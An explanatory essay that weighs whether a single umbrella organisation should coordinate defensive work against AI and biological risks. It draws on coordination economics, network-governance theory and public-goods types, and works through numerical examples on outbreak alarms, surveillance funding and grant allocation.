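# Should one umbrella organisation coordinate defences against AI and biological risks?

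## What defensive work is and how it can be coordinated

Defensive work against AI and biological risks means the research, tools and institutions meant to prevent, detect or withstand harm from AI systems or from biological agents, such as disease-causing viruses and bacteria. Governments, AI companies, charitable foundations and non-profits all do some of it, mostly without a common plan. Some people who worry about these risks want an umbrella organisation, whose members would remain legally separate, to coordinate the work. Others fear the influence such a body would have over how societies protect themselves, and the consequences if it failed.

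This definition is wider than some in the literature. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of reducing harm from AI. Developers can change what a model can do and who can use it, or the rest of society can adapt while the models stay as they are. Adaptation can make a harmful use harder to attempt, stop the attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage if it succeeds. The paper's running example is phishing, e-mail that tricks staff into giving a thief access to a company's systems. The company can hide its employees' addresses, train them to spot fake e-mails, or plant false documents among the real ones so the thief gains less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, reserves the term "defensive technologies" for tools that leave the risky technology itself unmodified. But a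 coordinator would have to deal with both kinds of work, because the same bodies often pay for both. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the AI company OpenAI, puts biological defence, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models into a single programme (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*).

In biology the work starts with noticing an outbreak. Transformer's *The quest to build better defenses for AI risks* describes the Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American project that collects wastewater, maps the genetic material of the viruses in it and searches the results for pathogens that other systems would miss. The worry is that someone could engineer a virus to spread widely before anyone notices it. In early 2025 the project expected that within six months it could spot a blatantly engineered virus before about 1% of people had been infected. Detection at that stage would make a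 pandemic less severe but wouldn't prevent it, so other defences are also needed.

Vaccines are a slow defence against a new biological threat. The 100 Days Mission, an international goal, is to have vaccines, tests and treatments available within 100 days of identifying a threat. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that CEPI, a coalition that finances vaccine development, is using an OpenAI model to work towards this goal, including against an Ebola strain that had no licensed vaccine in May 2026. But the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its first detection. Until a vaccine arrives, people would depend on respirators and air filters bought in advance. A biosecurity strategy from the research organisation RAND (2026) combines nine measures because an attacker could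 get round any one of them.

Cybersecurity is a simpler case. Software contains flaws that nobody has noticed yet, and whoever finds one first can repair it or exploit it. AI agents now do part of the searching. One of them, Google's Big Sleep, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Attackers can use these agents too, so the agents help defence only if defenders get them earlier or use them more widely.

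Testing before release is the plainest example of defensive work on the safety of AI models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Edwards (2026) notes in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can then measure what a model might do for someone who had got past those safeguards.

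### Why there is too little of it

Much of this work protects people who do not pay for it. Suppose a wastewater station costs a city $10 million a year, and its early warnings are worth $4 million a year to that city and to each of four others that its travellers visit. The total benefit is $20 million a year, but no city will build the station alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $4 million. Each city does best if a neighbour builds it, a problem economists call free-riding. If all five cities are in one country, the state can tax them and build the station. No government can tax other countries, which is why The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2021) concludes that pandemic preparedness needs worldwide coordination of policy and money. Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) similarly describes safety and security in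 general as goods that markets often undersupply.

The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) estimates that the world needs an extra $15 billion a year for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response, and has fallen far short of it. It also estimates that future pandemics will cost over $700 billion a year on average. On these estimates, the extra money would pay for itself if it cut expected losses by a little over 2%, though it is unclear what share of the losses it would prevent. In 2022 high-income countries spent about $122 per person on preparedness, while low-income countries spent about $3.50, most of it from foreign sources. The panel advocates more spending, and CEPI and the foundation Coefficient Giving support its secretariat, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High-Level Independent Panel on Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response*.

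Free-riding is only part of the explanation. Rocco Casagrande, who leads work on biological risk at Deloitte Consulting, told Transformer that in many cases the technology already exists but demand has been missing. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave one reason, which is that society gets little chance to learn from small failures. In cybersecurity, thousands of hackers make huge numbers of attempts, so defenders can see patterns and adapt, but very few people ever attempt a biological attack, and a single success could kill millions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to two further causes. People and firms tend to neglect very unlikely disasters, and a government cannot credibly refuse to rescue victims or a critical industry afterwards, which weakens the incentive to take care beforehand.

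AI has a similar problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of agreement among AI researchers, says that market incentives alone did not prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents, even though researchers had predicted them and had known for years how to mitigate them. The shortage of defensive work is probably mildest where whoever pays for it keeps most of the benefit. Large companies can spend heavily on securing their own systems, but Zaremba expects less wealthy institutions to have a much harder time. An umbrella organisation could share out the cost of a wastewater network or of protecting small hospitals' computers, but it is less clear that it could persuade its members of a danger they have not seen.

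### Who does the work in late 2026

Public health agencies such as the World Health Organization and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention track outbreaks. Security agencies deal with attacks on computers. In May, TechTarget's *News brief* reported that two American agencies, CISA and the NSA, had issued guidance on AI agents with the Australian Signals Directorate and partners from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. AI security institutes, a newer kind of body, test advanced models for governments. Britain has the AI Security Institute, Australia has the AI Safety Institute, and CAISI plays a similar role in the United States.

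AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, work on the safety of their own models, and some also equip outside defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces a trusted access scheme, which gives vetted defenders AI capabilities that the company withholds from the public. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, the early users include SecureDNA, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Foundations such as the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving fund projects, and non-profits such as CEPI and SecureDNA run them.

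These categories already overlap. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the British institute created the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend, and that OpenAI contributed to it through a grant that Renaissance Philanthropy administers.

### Four forms of coordination

Groups with a common goal can coordinate in four broad ways. A single agency absorbs the groups and directs their work. An umbrella organisation leaves them legally separate and coordinates them from outside, without doing the front-line work itself. A lead organisation is one of the groups, usually a large one, and coordinates the others alongside its own work. A loose network has no body above its members, who cooperate by agreement.

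Provan and Kenis's *Modes of Network Governance* defines a network as three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal. It distinguishes three forms of network, which correspond to the umbrella, the lead organisation and the loose network. The single agency is not a network under this definition because its parts are no longer autonomous.

In a hypothetical region, five groups work on outbreak detection: a wastewater laboratory, a hospital chain that reports unusual illnesses, a company that tests airport passengers, a university team that writes detection software, and a charity that monitors camps for displaced people.

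| Form | Who decides | Who pays | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agency | The agency's director | The agency, from one budget | No group; staff can only resign |
| Umbrella organisation | A sixth body on shared matters, under a board from the five groups; each group on its own affairs | Members through dues, or an outside funder | Any group, unless the law or a funder requires membership |
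| Lead organisation | The hospital chain on shared matters | The hospital chain, the other members, or funders whose grants pass through it | Any group, though it may lose grants |
| Loose network | All five, by agreement | Each group for itself | Any group, at any time |

The form matters most when the groups disagree. Suppose they need a rule for how many unexplained signals justify a public alarm. The hospital chain wants a low number so that it can free beds early. The airport company wants a high one because a false alarm empties the terminal. In a single agency, the director picks a number and the airport unit applies it. Under an umbrella, staff propose a number, the board votes, and the airport company complies or leaves. If the hospital chain leads, the low number will probably win; Provan and Kenis observe that a network's goals may be close to those of its lead organisation. In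 a loose network, the five groups try to agree, and if they never do, the airport company keeps its own number.

An umbrella organisation cannot command its members. Members of a network typically follow its rules voluntarily, and the coordinating body can influence them only through the money, data and perhaps reputation they would lose by leaving. A body with nothing to offer therefore cannot coordinate anyone, while one that controls most of the grants in a field could be almost as hard to leave as an agency, even if membership is formally voluntary.

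Provan and Kenis propose that the best form depends on how widely the members trust one another, how many there are, how far they agree on goals, and how much the joint task demands skills that individual members may lack. Loose networks suit small groups with dense trust and shared goals, probably fewer than six to eight organisations. This is partly because the number of pairs rises quickly with membership, from 10 among five groups to 190 among twenty. Umbrella bodies can handle the largest memberships but need fairly high agreement on goals, while lead organisations can manage with less agreement.

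These propositions give conflicting guidance for AI and biological defence. The field has far more than eight organisations, which favours an umbrella, but competing AI companies and rival governments may not agree on enough to sustain one. The propositions are also theoretical, drawn by Provan and Kenis from earlier studies and their own observations. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a systematic review of the empirical papers that cite them, concludes that their approach has become an established research agenda over 15 years. Their vocabulary is therefore better established than any prediction about a particular field.

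### Coordination and centralisation

Coordination means that the actions of separate groups fit together. Centralisation means moving decisions, money or information from many organisations to one. Either can occur without the other. If the five groups happen to buy machines that store results in the same file format, their data fit together even though nobody planned it. If a single agency's hospital and wastewater units keep incompatible databases, the agency is centralised but poorly coordinated.

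Governments already coordinate on AI without a body above them. The British and Australian institutes have agreed to share information on advanced models and develop common practice for testing them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. A statement from autumn 2026, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, commits Britain and Canada to work on interoperable security standards, which would let each country recognise the other's practices without adopting a single rulebook. Both agreements are between two willing countries, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when a partner refuses or when fifty countries have to agree.

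The main dispute over an umbrella organisation is whether coordination on the necessary scale requires centralisation. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that "a multilateral umbrella organization is essential" for coordinating independent laboratories that would build defences against rogue AI systems. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for defensive technologies that do not depend on "handing over more power to centralized authorities". Their views are closer than these quotations suggest, since Bengio has also described the proposed laboratories as a "decentralized, coordinated and multilateral network". The remaining dispute is over how independent such laboratories would stay under a body that set their standards and pooled some of their money.

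The answer may differ from one part of the work to another. The five detection groups could send all their warnings to one office while each kept its own budget. Coordinating defensive work involves five main tasks:

- choosing projects and distributing money
- collecting warnings of misuse and attack
- deciding who may publish or use dangerous knowledge and models
- setting common safety standards
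- leading the response to an emergency

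## When coordination needs a central decision-maker

After the September 2001 attacks, Americans argued over whether one director should oversee all the country's intelligence agencies. Jim Ramstad, a member of Congress, wanted a director so that the agencies would coordinate better. Joe Galloway, a military consultant, thought some competition and independence among them was good. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) uses this dispute to introduce an economic model from Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek's 2008 paper of the same name. The model concerns companies with several divisions, but the algebra would apply equally well to agencies or charities. It deals with who should decide, while a separate theory, about shared goods, deals with whose effort determines how well everyone is protected.

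### Two divisions and a headquarters

In the model, two divisions each have one decision to make, d1 and d2. Each also has a local condition, θ1 or θ2, which is the decision that would suit it best if it were alone in the world. Division 1 loses

(d1 − θ1)² + δ(d1 − d2)²

and division 2 loses the mirror image, (d2 − θ2)² + δ(d1 − d2)². The first term is the cost of a decision that fits local conditions badly. The second is the cost of two decisions that fail to match, and δ measures how much matching matters compared with local fit. Because the gaps are squared, a gap twice as wide costs four times as much.

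The hospital chain and the airport company that disagree about outbreak alarms fit this description. Each group's decision is the number of unexplained signals at which it raises an alarm, measured relative to a middling number. The airport company wants a high threshold (θ1 = +1) and the hospital chain a low one (θ2 = −1). Different thresholds hurt both, because the public hears an alarm from one group and nothing from the other. Let δ = 1.

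If each group used its own ideal threshold, the gap between them would be 2 and the total loss would be 8. Thresholds of +0.2 and −0.2 give the lowest possible total loss, 1.60. Each group then loses 0.64 because its threshold is 0.8 from its ideal, and 0.16 because the two thresholds still differ. Closing the gap entirely, with both thresholds at 0, would raise each group's loss from 0.80 to 1.00.

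Suppose instead that nobody is in charge, each group knows the other's situation, and each cares only about its own loss. Each still compromises, but by less than a central decision-maker would choose, because it ignores the other's share of the damage from a mismatch. They settle at +1/3 and −1/3, and their combined loss is 1.78. The table also covers cases where the decision-makers know less and cases where both groups have the same condition, +1.

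| Who decides | What they know | Decisions when conditions are +1 and −1 | Total loss | Total loss if both conditions are +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A centre seeking the lowest total | Both conditions | +0.2 and −0.2 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Two self-interested divisions | Both conditions | +0.33 and −0.33 | 1.78 | 0 |
| A centre seeking the lowest total | Neither condition | 0 and 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Two self-interested divisions | Own condition only | +0.5 and −0.5 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

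Moving the decision from informed divisions to an equally informed centre saves 0.18, while informing an ignorant centre saves 0.40. So in this example a centre is worth having only if it knows a lot about its members.

Divisions that know only their own conditions do worst when those conditions are opposed, because each moves halfway towards where it expects the other to be, which is 0 on average. But if like and unlike conditions are equally probable, the divisions' average loss is 1.50, while that of a centre that knows neither division's conditions is still 2.00. A centre that imposes a uniform rule without knowing its members' conditions compares well only when their needs are in fact opposed.

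### Why members exaggerate

Most real headquarters have some information, and much of it comes from the people they then overrule. In the model, this information arrives as "cheap talk", meaning messages that take no effort to send and that nobody can check. Headquarters also cannot commit in advance to how it will respond to them.

Suppose the airport company truthfully tells headquarters that its condition is +1, and headquarters has no reason to think the hospital's condition is high or low. Headquarters would set the airport's threshold at +0.6, pulling it towards the middle for the hospital's sake. The airport company wants a higher threshold, so with δ = 1 it does best if headquarters believes its condition is 1.5. If it talks directly to the hospital chain, it would like the hospital to believe the airport's condition is 3. It has less to gain from misleading headquarters because headquarters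 counts the airport's loss as well as the hospital's, whereas the hospital cares only about its own.

The listeners know all this and discount what they hear, so only vague information gets through. Alonso and colleagues show that a manager can credibly convey only which range the local condition falls in, and that the ranges widen as conditions become more extreme. This is a problem for a body that handles outbreak alarms, because it would learn least precisely about the most unusual local situations.

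As the need to coordinate (δ) rises, divisions exaggerate more to headquarters and less to each other. Headquarters gives less weight to each division's own circumstances, so the divisions exaggerate to compensate. Two divisions dealing directly with each other listen more closely because both want to avoid a harmful mismatch, which gives each less reason to exaggerate. At δ = 10, the airport company would like headquarters to believe 1.9 and would like the hospital to believe 2.1, which is nearly the same.

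Whether a headquarters is worthwhile then depends on how selfish the managers are. Suppose each manager puts a weight of λ on their own division's losses and 1 − λ on the other's, so that λ = 1/2 means impartiality and λ = 1 means complete self-interest. If λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, letting the divisions decide is better at every finite δ above zero. If δ is small enough, it is better even when managers are completely selfish. A headquarters is better when λ and δ are both large enough. With completely selfish managers, the paper's formulas imply that this happens once δ exceeds roughly 0.2.

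The same formulas give the size of the losses. Each loss below is an average over many possible local conditions, expressed as a multiple of the total variance of those conditions (a measure of how spread out they are).

| Managers' weight on their own division | δ | Lowest possible loss | Headquarters decides | Divisions decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
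| λ = 0.6 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.421 | 0.420 |

The surprising claim that divisions can do better alone even when coordination is vital is correct, but the margins are tiny. With λ = 0.6, their advantage is about 0.4% at δ = 1 and under 0.1% at δ = 10. When managers' interests are that closely aligned, it hardly matters who decides. At δ = 1, choosing the better structure for completely selfish managers improves the outcome by 0.04. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.6 improves it by about the same amount if headquarters decides, and by 0.08 if the divisions do. Someone designing an umbrella organisation should therefore consider its members' incentives as well as its powers.

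Some firms seem to have learned that divisions coordinate better when their managers are rewarded for helping the rest of the company. Before 1918, managers at General Motors received a fixed share of their own division's profits, whatever the company earned. The company later set up committees where engineers from different divisions could share information, and a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to the whole company. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, thought the bonus plan mattered almost as much as the committees in making decentralisation work. BP's exploration arm, which split into almost 50 semi-autonomous units in the early 1990s, combined peer groups with promotions that favoured managers who helped other units. These are anecdotes about successful companies, and Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that had tested their predictions.

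The economist Scott Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives a different kind of example. Neighbouring countries almost always drive on the same side of the road. Sweden switched sides in 1967 to reduce accidents, without needing an order from an international body. Countries can coordinate on this by watching one another because matching is very important and local preferences hardly matter. Civil aviation is harder to coordinate because pilots and controllers from many countries need a shared language at the same moment, and a United Nations agency sets the rules for that language.

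The model's result also weakens when the divisions are unequal. If one division moves first, is larger, or cares more about matching, a headquarters does better for any degree of bias once coordination is important enough. Divisions whose interests are very close still do better alone if they do not differ too much in size. Defensive work involves a few very large AI companies and governments alongside many small non-profits, so the unequal cases probably describe it better than the symmetrical one.

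### What happened when people played the game

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019), in *Communication and behavior in organizations*, tested the model in an experiment with 238 undergraduates in Mexico City. In some sessions, pairs of students acted as selfish divisions, sent each other messages and then made their own decisions. In others, a third student, whose pay depended on the average result, received the messages and decided for both. Matching the two decisions counted for either 25% or 75% of the stakes.

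The students communicated roughly as the theory predicts. When matching mattered less, they told a central decision-maker more than they told each other, and when it mattered more, the difference disappeared. The predicted decline in communication with the centre did not show up clearly. But the students used the information badly. Those deciding centrally gave matching too little weight, behaving as if it were 3% when it was 25%, and 36% when it was 75%. Those deciding for themselves gave it too much, behaving as if the same weights were 52% and 94%. Losses averaged 1.90 points a round, against 0.51 in the theoretical best case, and poor decisions rather than poor communication accounted for 94% of the excess.

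When matching had the lower weight, the centralised groups coordinated worse than the decentralised ones, which counts against the idea that centres are naturally good at coordinating. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suspected that uncertainty was the cause, and ran further sessions with 60 students in which everyone could see all the local conditions. The average distortions disappeared. An umbrella organisation that received wastewater readings directly, instead of its members' summaries, might therefore benefit in two ways. Its members could not exaggerate, and its staff would have less to guess about.

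Another experiment casts doubt on the assumption that members will mislead a centre. In *Truth Be Told: An Experimental Study of Communication and Centralization*, Cooper and Brandts (2018) let two divisions and a manager chat freely. Centralisation with free chat gave the best results of any arrangement, because the divisions almost never lied about their private information. By contrast, *Centralization vs. Decentralization*, an experiment on the governance of financial networks, found that once participants could communicate, shared authority produced good governance and the highest possible profits, while a single authority did not. Participants in that game were settling who owned claims to income, and people may behave worse when dividing money than when matching two product types. A central body that distributes grants would be both dividing money and coordinating its members' choices.

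It is unclear how far these results apply to rival governments. Students playing for modest sums have little reason to keep up a long-standing lie, while a government that conceals an outbreak may be protecting its trade. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt the simple prediction that having a central decision-maker improves coordination.

### Whose effort determines the level of protection

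In the model above, the two divisions need to match their decisions. In much defensive work, it matters more that members contribute enough. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed that contributions to a shared good simply add up, but that they can combine in other ways. Suppose three countries, A, B and C, put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9, and call the resulting level of protection X.

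| Type of shared good | Formula | X at efforts of 2, 5 and 9 | X if A adds 1 | X if B adds 1 | X if C adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | X = x1 + x2 + x3 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x1, x2, x3) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Best shot | X = max(x1, x2, x3) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, groups global shared goods in much the same way and calls the categories aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. He adds separate chapters on mutual restraint and common standards, where the difficulty is agreeing on what to do or not do.

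The type of good determines where extra money is useful. For a sum of efforts, extra money should go wherever effort is cheapest. For a weakest-link good, it should go to A, because anything B or C adds is wasted until A catches up. Raising protection from 2 to 7 would take 5 more units from A, 2 from B and none from C, though C may well be the only one that can afford to pay. For a best-shot good, all the money should go to C or to whoever is most likely to overtake it.

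Hirshleifer also argued that the three types differ in how badly voluntary effort falls short. With a weakest-link good, free-riding is pointless, because if country A relaxes and relies on its neighbours, everyone drops to A's level. With a best-shot good, everyone is tempted to wait for someone else, and the shortfall is worse than usual. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play games based on all three types, and the results strongly confirmed these expectations.

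Real weakest-link goods have been harder to supply than this suggests. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives the example of resistance to antibiotics and other drugs. A resistant microbe that emerges in one careless country can spread to all the others, yet in 2006 very little was being done about it, although effective methods existed. A country may also be willing but unable to do its share, and countries may not know how much effort the others are willing to make. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, by Barbieri and Malueg, analyses the case where each participant knows only its own costs. It finds that the participants could settle at several levels of effort, and that even the best of these is inefficient.

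Smallpox eradication shows what a central body can add. Eradication is a pure weakest-link good, because a disease that survives in one country can spread back to the others. Barrett cites figures that put international aid at about $100 million over roughly ten years and the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, the effort nearly failed. Some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease, yet they still bore two-thirds of the costs within their own borders. About a third of the outside money came from compulsory contributions that the World Health Organization's members had voted for, and voluntary contributions were meagre. The organisation coordinated the campaign but could not command anyone. It had no power to bring about the pause in Sudan's civil war that may have been essential to eradication.

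A weakest-link good seems to require a body that can send money to the weakest member and check how that member spends it. This is real centralisation, but much less than if the body ran each country's vaccination programme.

Best-shot goods often need no international body. If something costs $10 billion and is worth $12 billion to one country, that country has reason to pay for it alone, even if others gain too. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research behind both of the main polio vaccines, and the whole world has used them since. *International cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* argues that many tasks in controlling an infectious disease can only be done effectively through international cooperation, but inventing a vaccine need not be one of them. It does require cooperation when no single country would gain enough to pay for it alone, just as the wastewater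 station was worth building for five cities together but not for any one of them. European governments faced a similar problem with large particle physics experiments, and created CERN, a jointly funded laboratory, by treaty. Diseases that affect only poor countries are a harder case, because the countries that would benefit cannot raise the money.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, raise the possibility that powerful states could supply some AI safety in this way out of self-interest, for instance by setting and enforcing standards that suit them. They also warn that several great powers acting separately may race each other and undo part of the benefit. Some safety work advances or requires AI capabilities, so a leading country may be reluctant to share its best shot with others.

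### Four kinds of defensive work

Few real tasks fit one type perfectly. The table gives the closest fit for four of them and the main complication.

| Work | Closest type | Reason | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak surveillance | Weakest link at the start of an outbreak | A new disease can spread unnoticed from the place with the poorest monitoring | Once it is spreading, every extra station adds to the picture, as in a sum of efforts |
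| DNA-order screening | Weakest link | A customer whom one supplier refuses can try a less careful one | Searching for that supplier takes time and may attract attention |
| Vaccine invention | Best shot | One good vaccine can protect everybody | Making and delivering enough doses depends on the sum of many efforts |
| AI model security | Weakest link among developers with similarly capable models | A thief needs to rob only one of them | A better security method is a best shot, because one developer can invent it for all |

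In surveillance, the type can change with the threat. If a stealthy virus is already in many cities, the first wastewater station to detect it can alert the others, which makes early detection closer to a best shot. If the outbreak has only just begun, early warning depends on the nearest station and the local government's willingness to report. China kept the SARS outbreak secret at first, and the disease reached the rest of the world within weeks. International rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

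DNA-order screening falls somewhere between a weakest link and a sum. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for such cases. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3

If all the weights are 1, protection is the ordinary sum of the contributions. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, protection depends only on the weakest link. Suppose three suppliers screen with levels of care of 2, 5 and 9, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Protection is then 2 + 2.5 + 0.9, or 5.4. Improving the least careful supplier is still the best use of money, but the others' care also adds protection. Nobody has measured the true weights here, and they would depend on how persistent an attacker is.

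The risk from an AI company with weak security depends largely on how far ahead the leading company is. If one company has a model far more dangerous than any other, its own security matters most, and a competitor with weak security adds little risk. If five companies have equally dangerous models, overall security is only as good as that of the least secure company. This gives the more careful companies a selfish reason to help the others, even though they may be commercial rivals. Blomquist and colleagues add that calling AI safety a shared responsibility must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have most of the power to make development safe. Under a weakest-link rule, the responsible party is whoever holds a dangerous model and guards it badly.

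### Power, consent and change

Both theories make favourable assumptions about the centre. In the alarm example, the centre wants the lowest total loss. Suppose instead that the hospital chain controls the centre and sets both thresholds to −1. The hospital chain then loses nothing and the airport company loses 4. The total loss of 4.00 is worse than any row of the earlier table, including the one in which the two groups barely know each other's circumstances. Alonso and colleagues note that their results broadly hold even if headquarters is not perfectly impartial. Still, when the members' needs differ this much, a centre controlled by one member can produce a larger total loss than having no centre. The model cannot be used to estimate how likely such control is.

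The headquarters in the model can also enforce its decision, which an umbrella organisation often cannot. If the headquarters is well informed, each group loses 0.80 under its plan and 0.89 without it, so both have reason to stay. If it is uninformed and sets both thresholds to 0, each loses 1.00 and would do better to leave. Even under the well-informed plan, each group has an incentive to deviate a little. If the airport company moved its threshold from +0.2 to +0.4 while the hospital stayed at −0.2, the company's loss would fall to 0.72 and the hospital's would rise to 1.00. An umbrella organisation would have to detect such changes and be able to respond, and the model covers neither.

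The formulas also don't address who is entitled to decide. They treat a unit of one member's losses as equal to a unit of another's, which is hard to accept when one loses passengers and the other loses patients. Barrett makes a related argument about states in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, where he says that peoples and governments want different things, so a world government would inevitably favour some groups over others, and that there is no ideal procedure for combining their preferences. He also observes that the permanent members of the Security Council have the most say in United Nations peacekeeping and pay most of its cost, and that sharing the cost more widely adds pressure to change who decides. An umbrella organisation that asked many countries for money but left the decisions to a few would probably face the same pressure. The imbalance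 is already large in AI, where a few countries develop the most advanced systems and most others only use them.

Finally, the basic versions of both theories describe a single round, whereas real organisations deal with one another for years. A member that exaggerates every year may lose its credibility, which could make a central body better informed than the model predicts. But a central body can also become outdated. The right structure for protecting one leading AI model may not suit a period in which a dozen developers have caught up, and an organisation that has acquired money and staff for one job may be slow to give them up when the job changes.

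## Choosing projects and distributing money

Defensive work needs someone to identify threats, judge which technologies would help defenders more than attackers, pay for them, and check that defenders use the result. An umbrella organisation could do just one of these jobs for its members.

### From a threat to a tool in use

In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange describes three steps in defensive acceleration, the strategy of using advanced AI to improve safety and security. First, a government or funder chooses the areas that matter most and finds technologies within them that probably favour defence. Second, it develops some of those technologies sooner, faster or further than others. Third, it plans in advance how to get the technologies to defenders, and carries out the plan once they exist.

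For Britain, Moulange takes the choice of area from the government's Strategic Defence Review, which singles out chemical and biological defence as urgent. Making this choice centrally seems sensible because it depends partly on secret intelligence and a country can have only a few priorities.

Judging individual technologies is harder. Drawing on a RAND paper, Moulange lists four advantages that attackers have in biology. Pathogens spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and deliver vaccines. Causing harm costs much less than protecting billions of people. An attacker needs only one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while defenders must prepare for all of them. An attacker can also keep trying, while defenders must not miss a single pandemic. Defenders, however, have more money and can mostly work in the open.

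He concludes that a tool which helps both sides equally is not good enough. AI that designs proteins can improve vaccines, but it can about as easily make a disease worse, which leaves attackers ahead because of their other advantages. He thinks forensic tools that trace an engineered pathogen to its laboratory favour defenders, because they deter attackers and give them nothing useful. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, suggests asking before a technology is developed how long a rival state and a terrorist group would each need to turn it into a weapon. Reviewers would have to guess, because such groups hide their work, and two competent reviewers could easily give different answers.

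Moulange thinks people most neglect the last step, getting defenders to use a tool. Researchers announce that an AI tool will speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers need it, whether it beats what they already use, or whether anyone has told them about it. Bad documentation may mean the tool takes a month to get working. He wants funders to confirm that defenders want a tool, give them early prototypes, and measure how much it helps. He suggests measuring this with randomised trials of expert defenders, like the existing trials of how much chatbots help students with laboratory biology.

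A funder that neglects adoption can waste most of its budget. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of producing a working tool, and defenders adopt one working tool in four. The project then has a 15% chance of helping anybody. Guaranteeing technical success would raise that to only 25%, while doubling the adoption rate would raise it to 30%.

Moulange thinks businesses are better at this step because customers pay only for something useful. But a lot of defensive work has no paying customers, and companies also abandon useful products. He cites GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine before essentially shelving it in favour of a more profitable shingles vaccine based on the same technology. The gap slowly closed because there were other funders. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity, later agreed to pay for the tuberculosis vaccine's final trial.

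### What one allocator could do better

A body that saw every application could notice, for example, that six groups were writing the same detection software and that nobody was testing air filters. It could also pay for projects too large for most donors. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems act as people intend. A dozen small foundations might have raised the same sum, but they would first have had to agree on Resolution's plan.

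A large funder can also move quickly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an AI safety institute. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Having so few people check a decision speeds it up but also makes mistakes more likely.

Funders' plans already overlap. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) sets out four priorities against engineered pandemics: protective equipment, safer buildings, systems that detect any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. The OpenAI Foundation's biological programme, as Zaremba describes it, includes all four. So much preparedness work is unfunded that the two funders are unlikely to buy too many respirators between them. It would be worse if each assumed the other was paying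 for something that neither had funded.

A shared register of grants and refusals would reduce gaps and duplication without giving anyone power over the money. Funders would also benefit from sharing the results of adoption trials. If vaccine developers ignored a tool in one trial, that result would be useful to every funder considering something similar.

Giving one body the decisions as well is riskier, because one mistaken theory could shape every decision. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, warns in the 2025 letter against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and spreads its AI money over several approaches. But the same leaders hire the people who choose those approaches, and everyone involved may share assumptions that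 none of them thinks to question.

### Five projects and one premise

Suppose five projects each have a 20% chance of producing a working defence, and one success is enough. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%.

Now suppose that all five depend on the same premise, such as the idea that AI can recognise an engineered virus from its genetic sequence alone. The premise has a 50% chance of being true. If it is, each project has a 40% chance of success, and if it isn't, they all fail. Each project's overall chance of success is still 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so a reviewer who assessed them one at a time would see no difference. But the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%.

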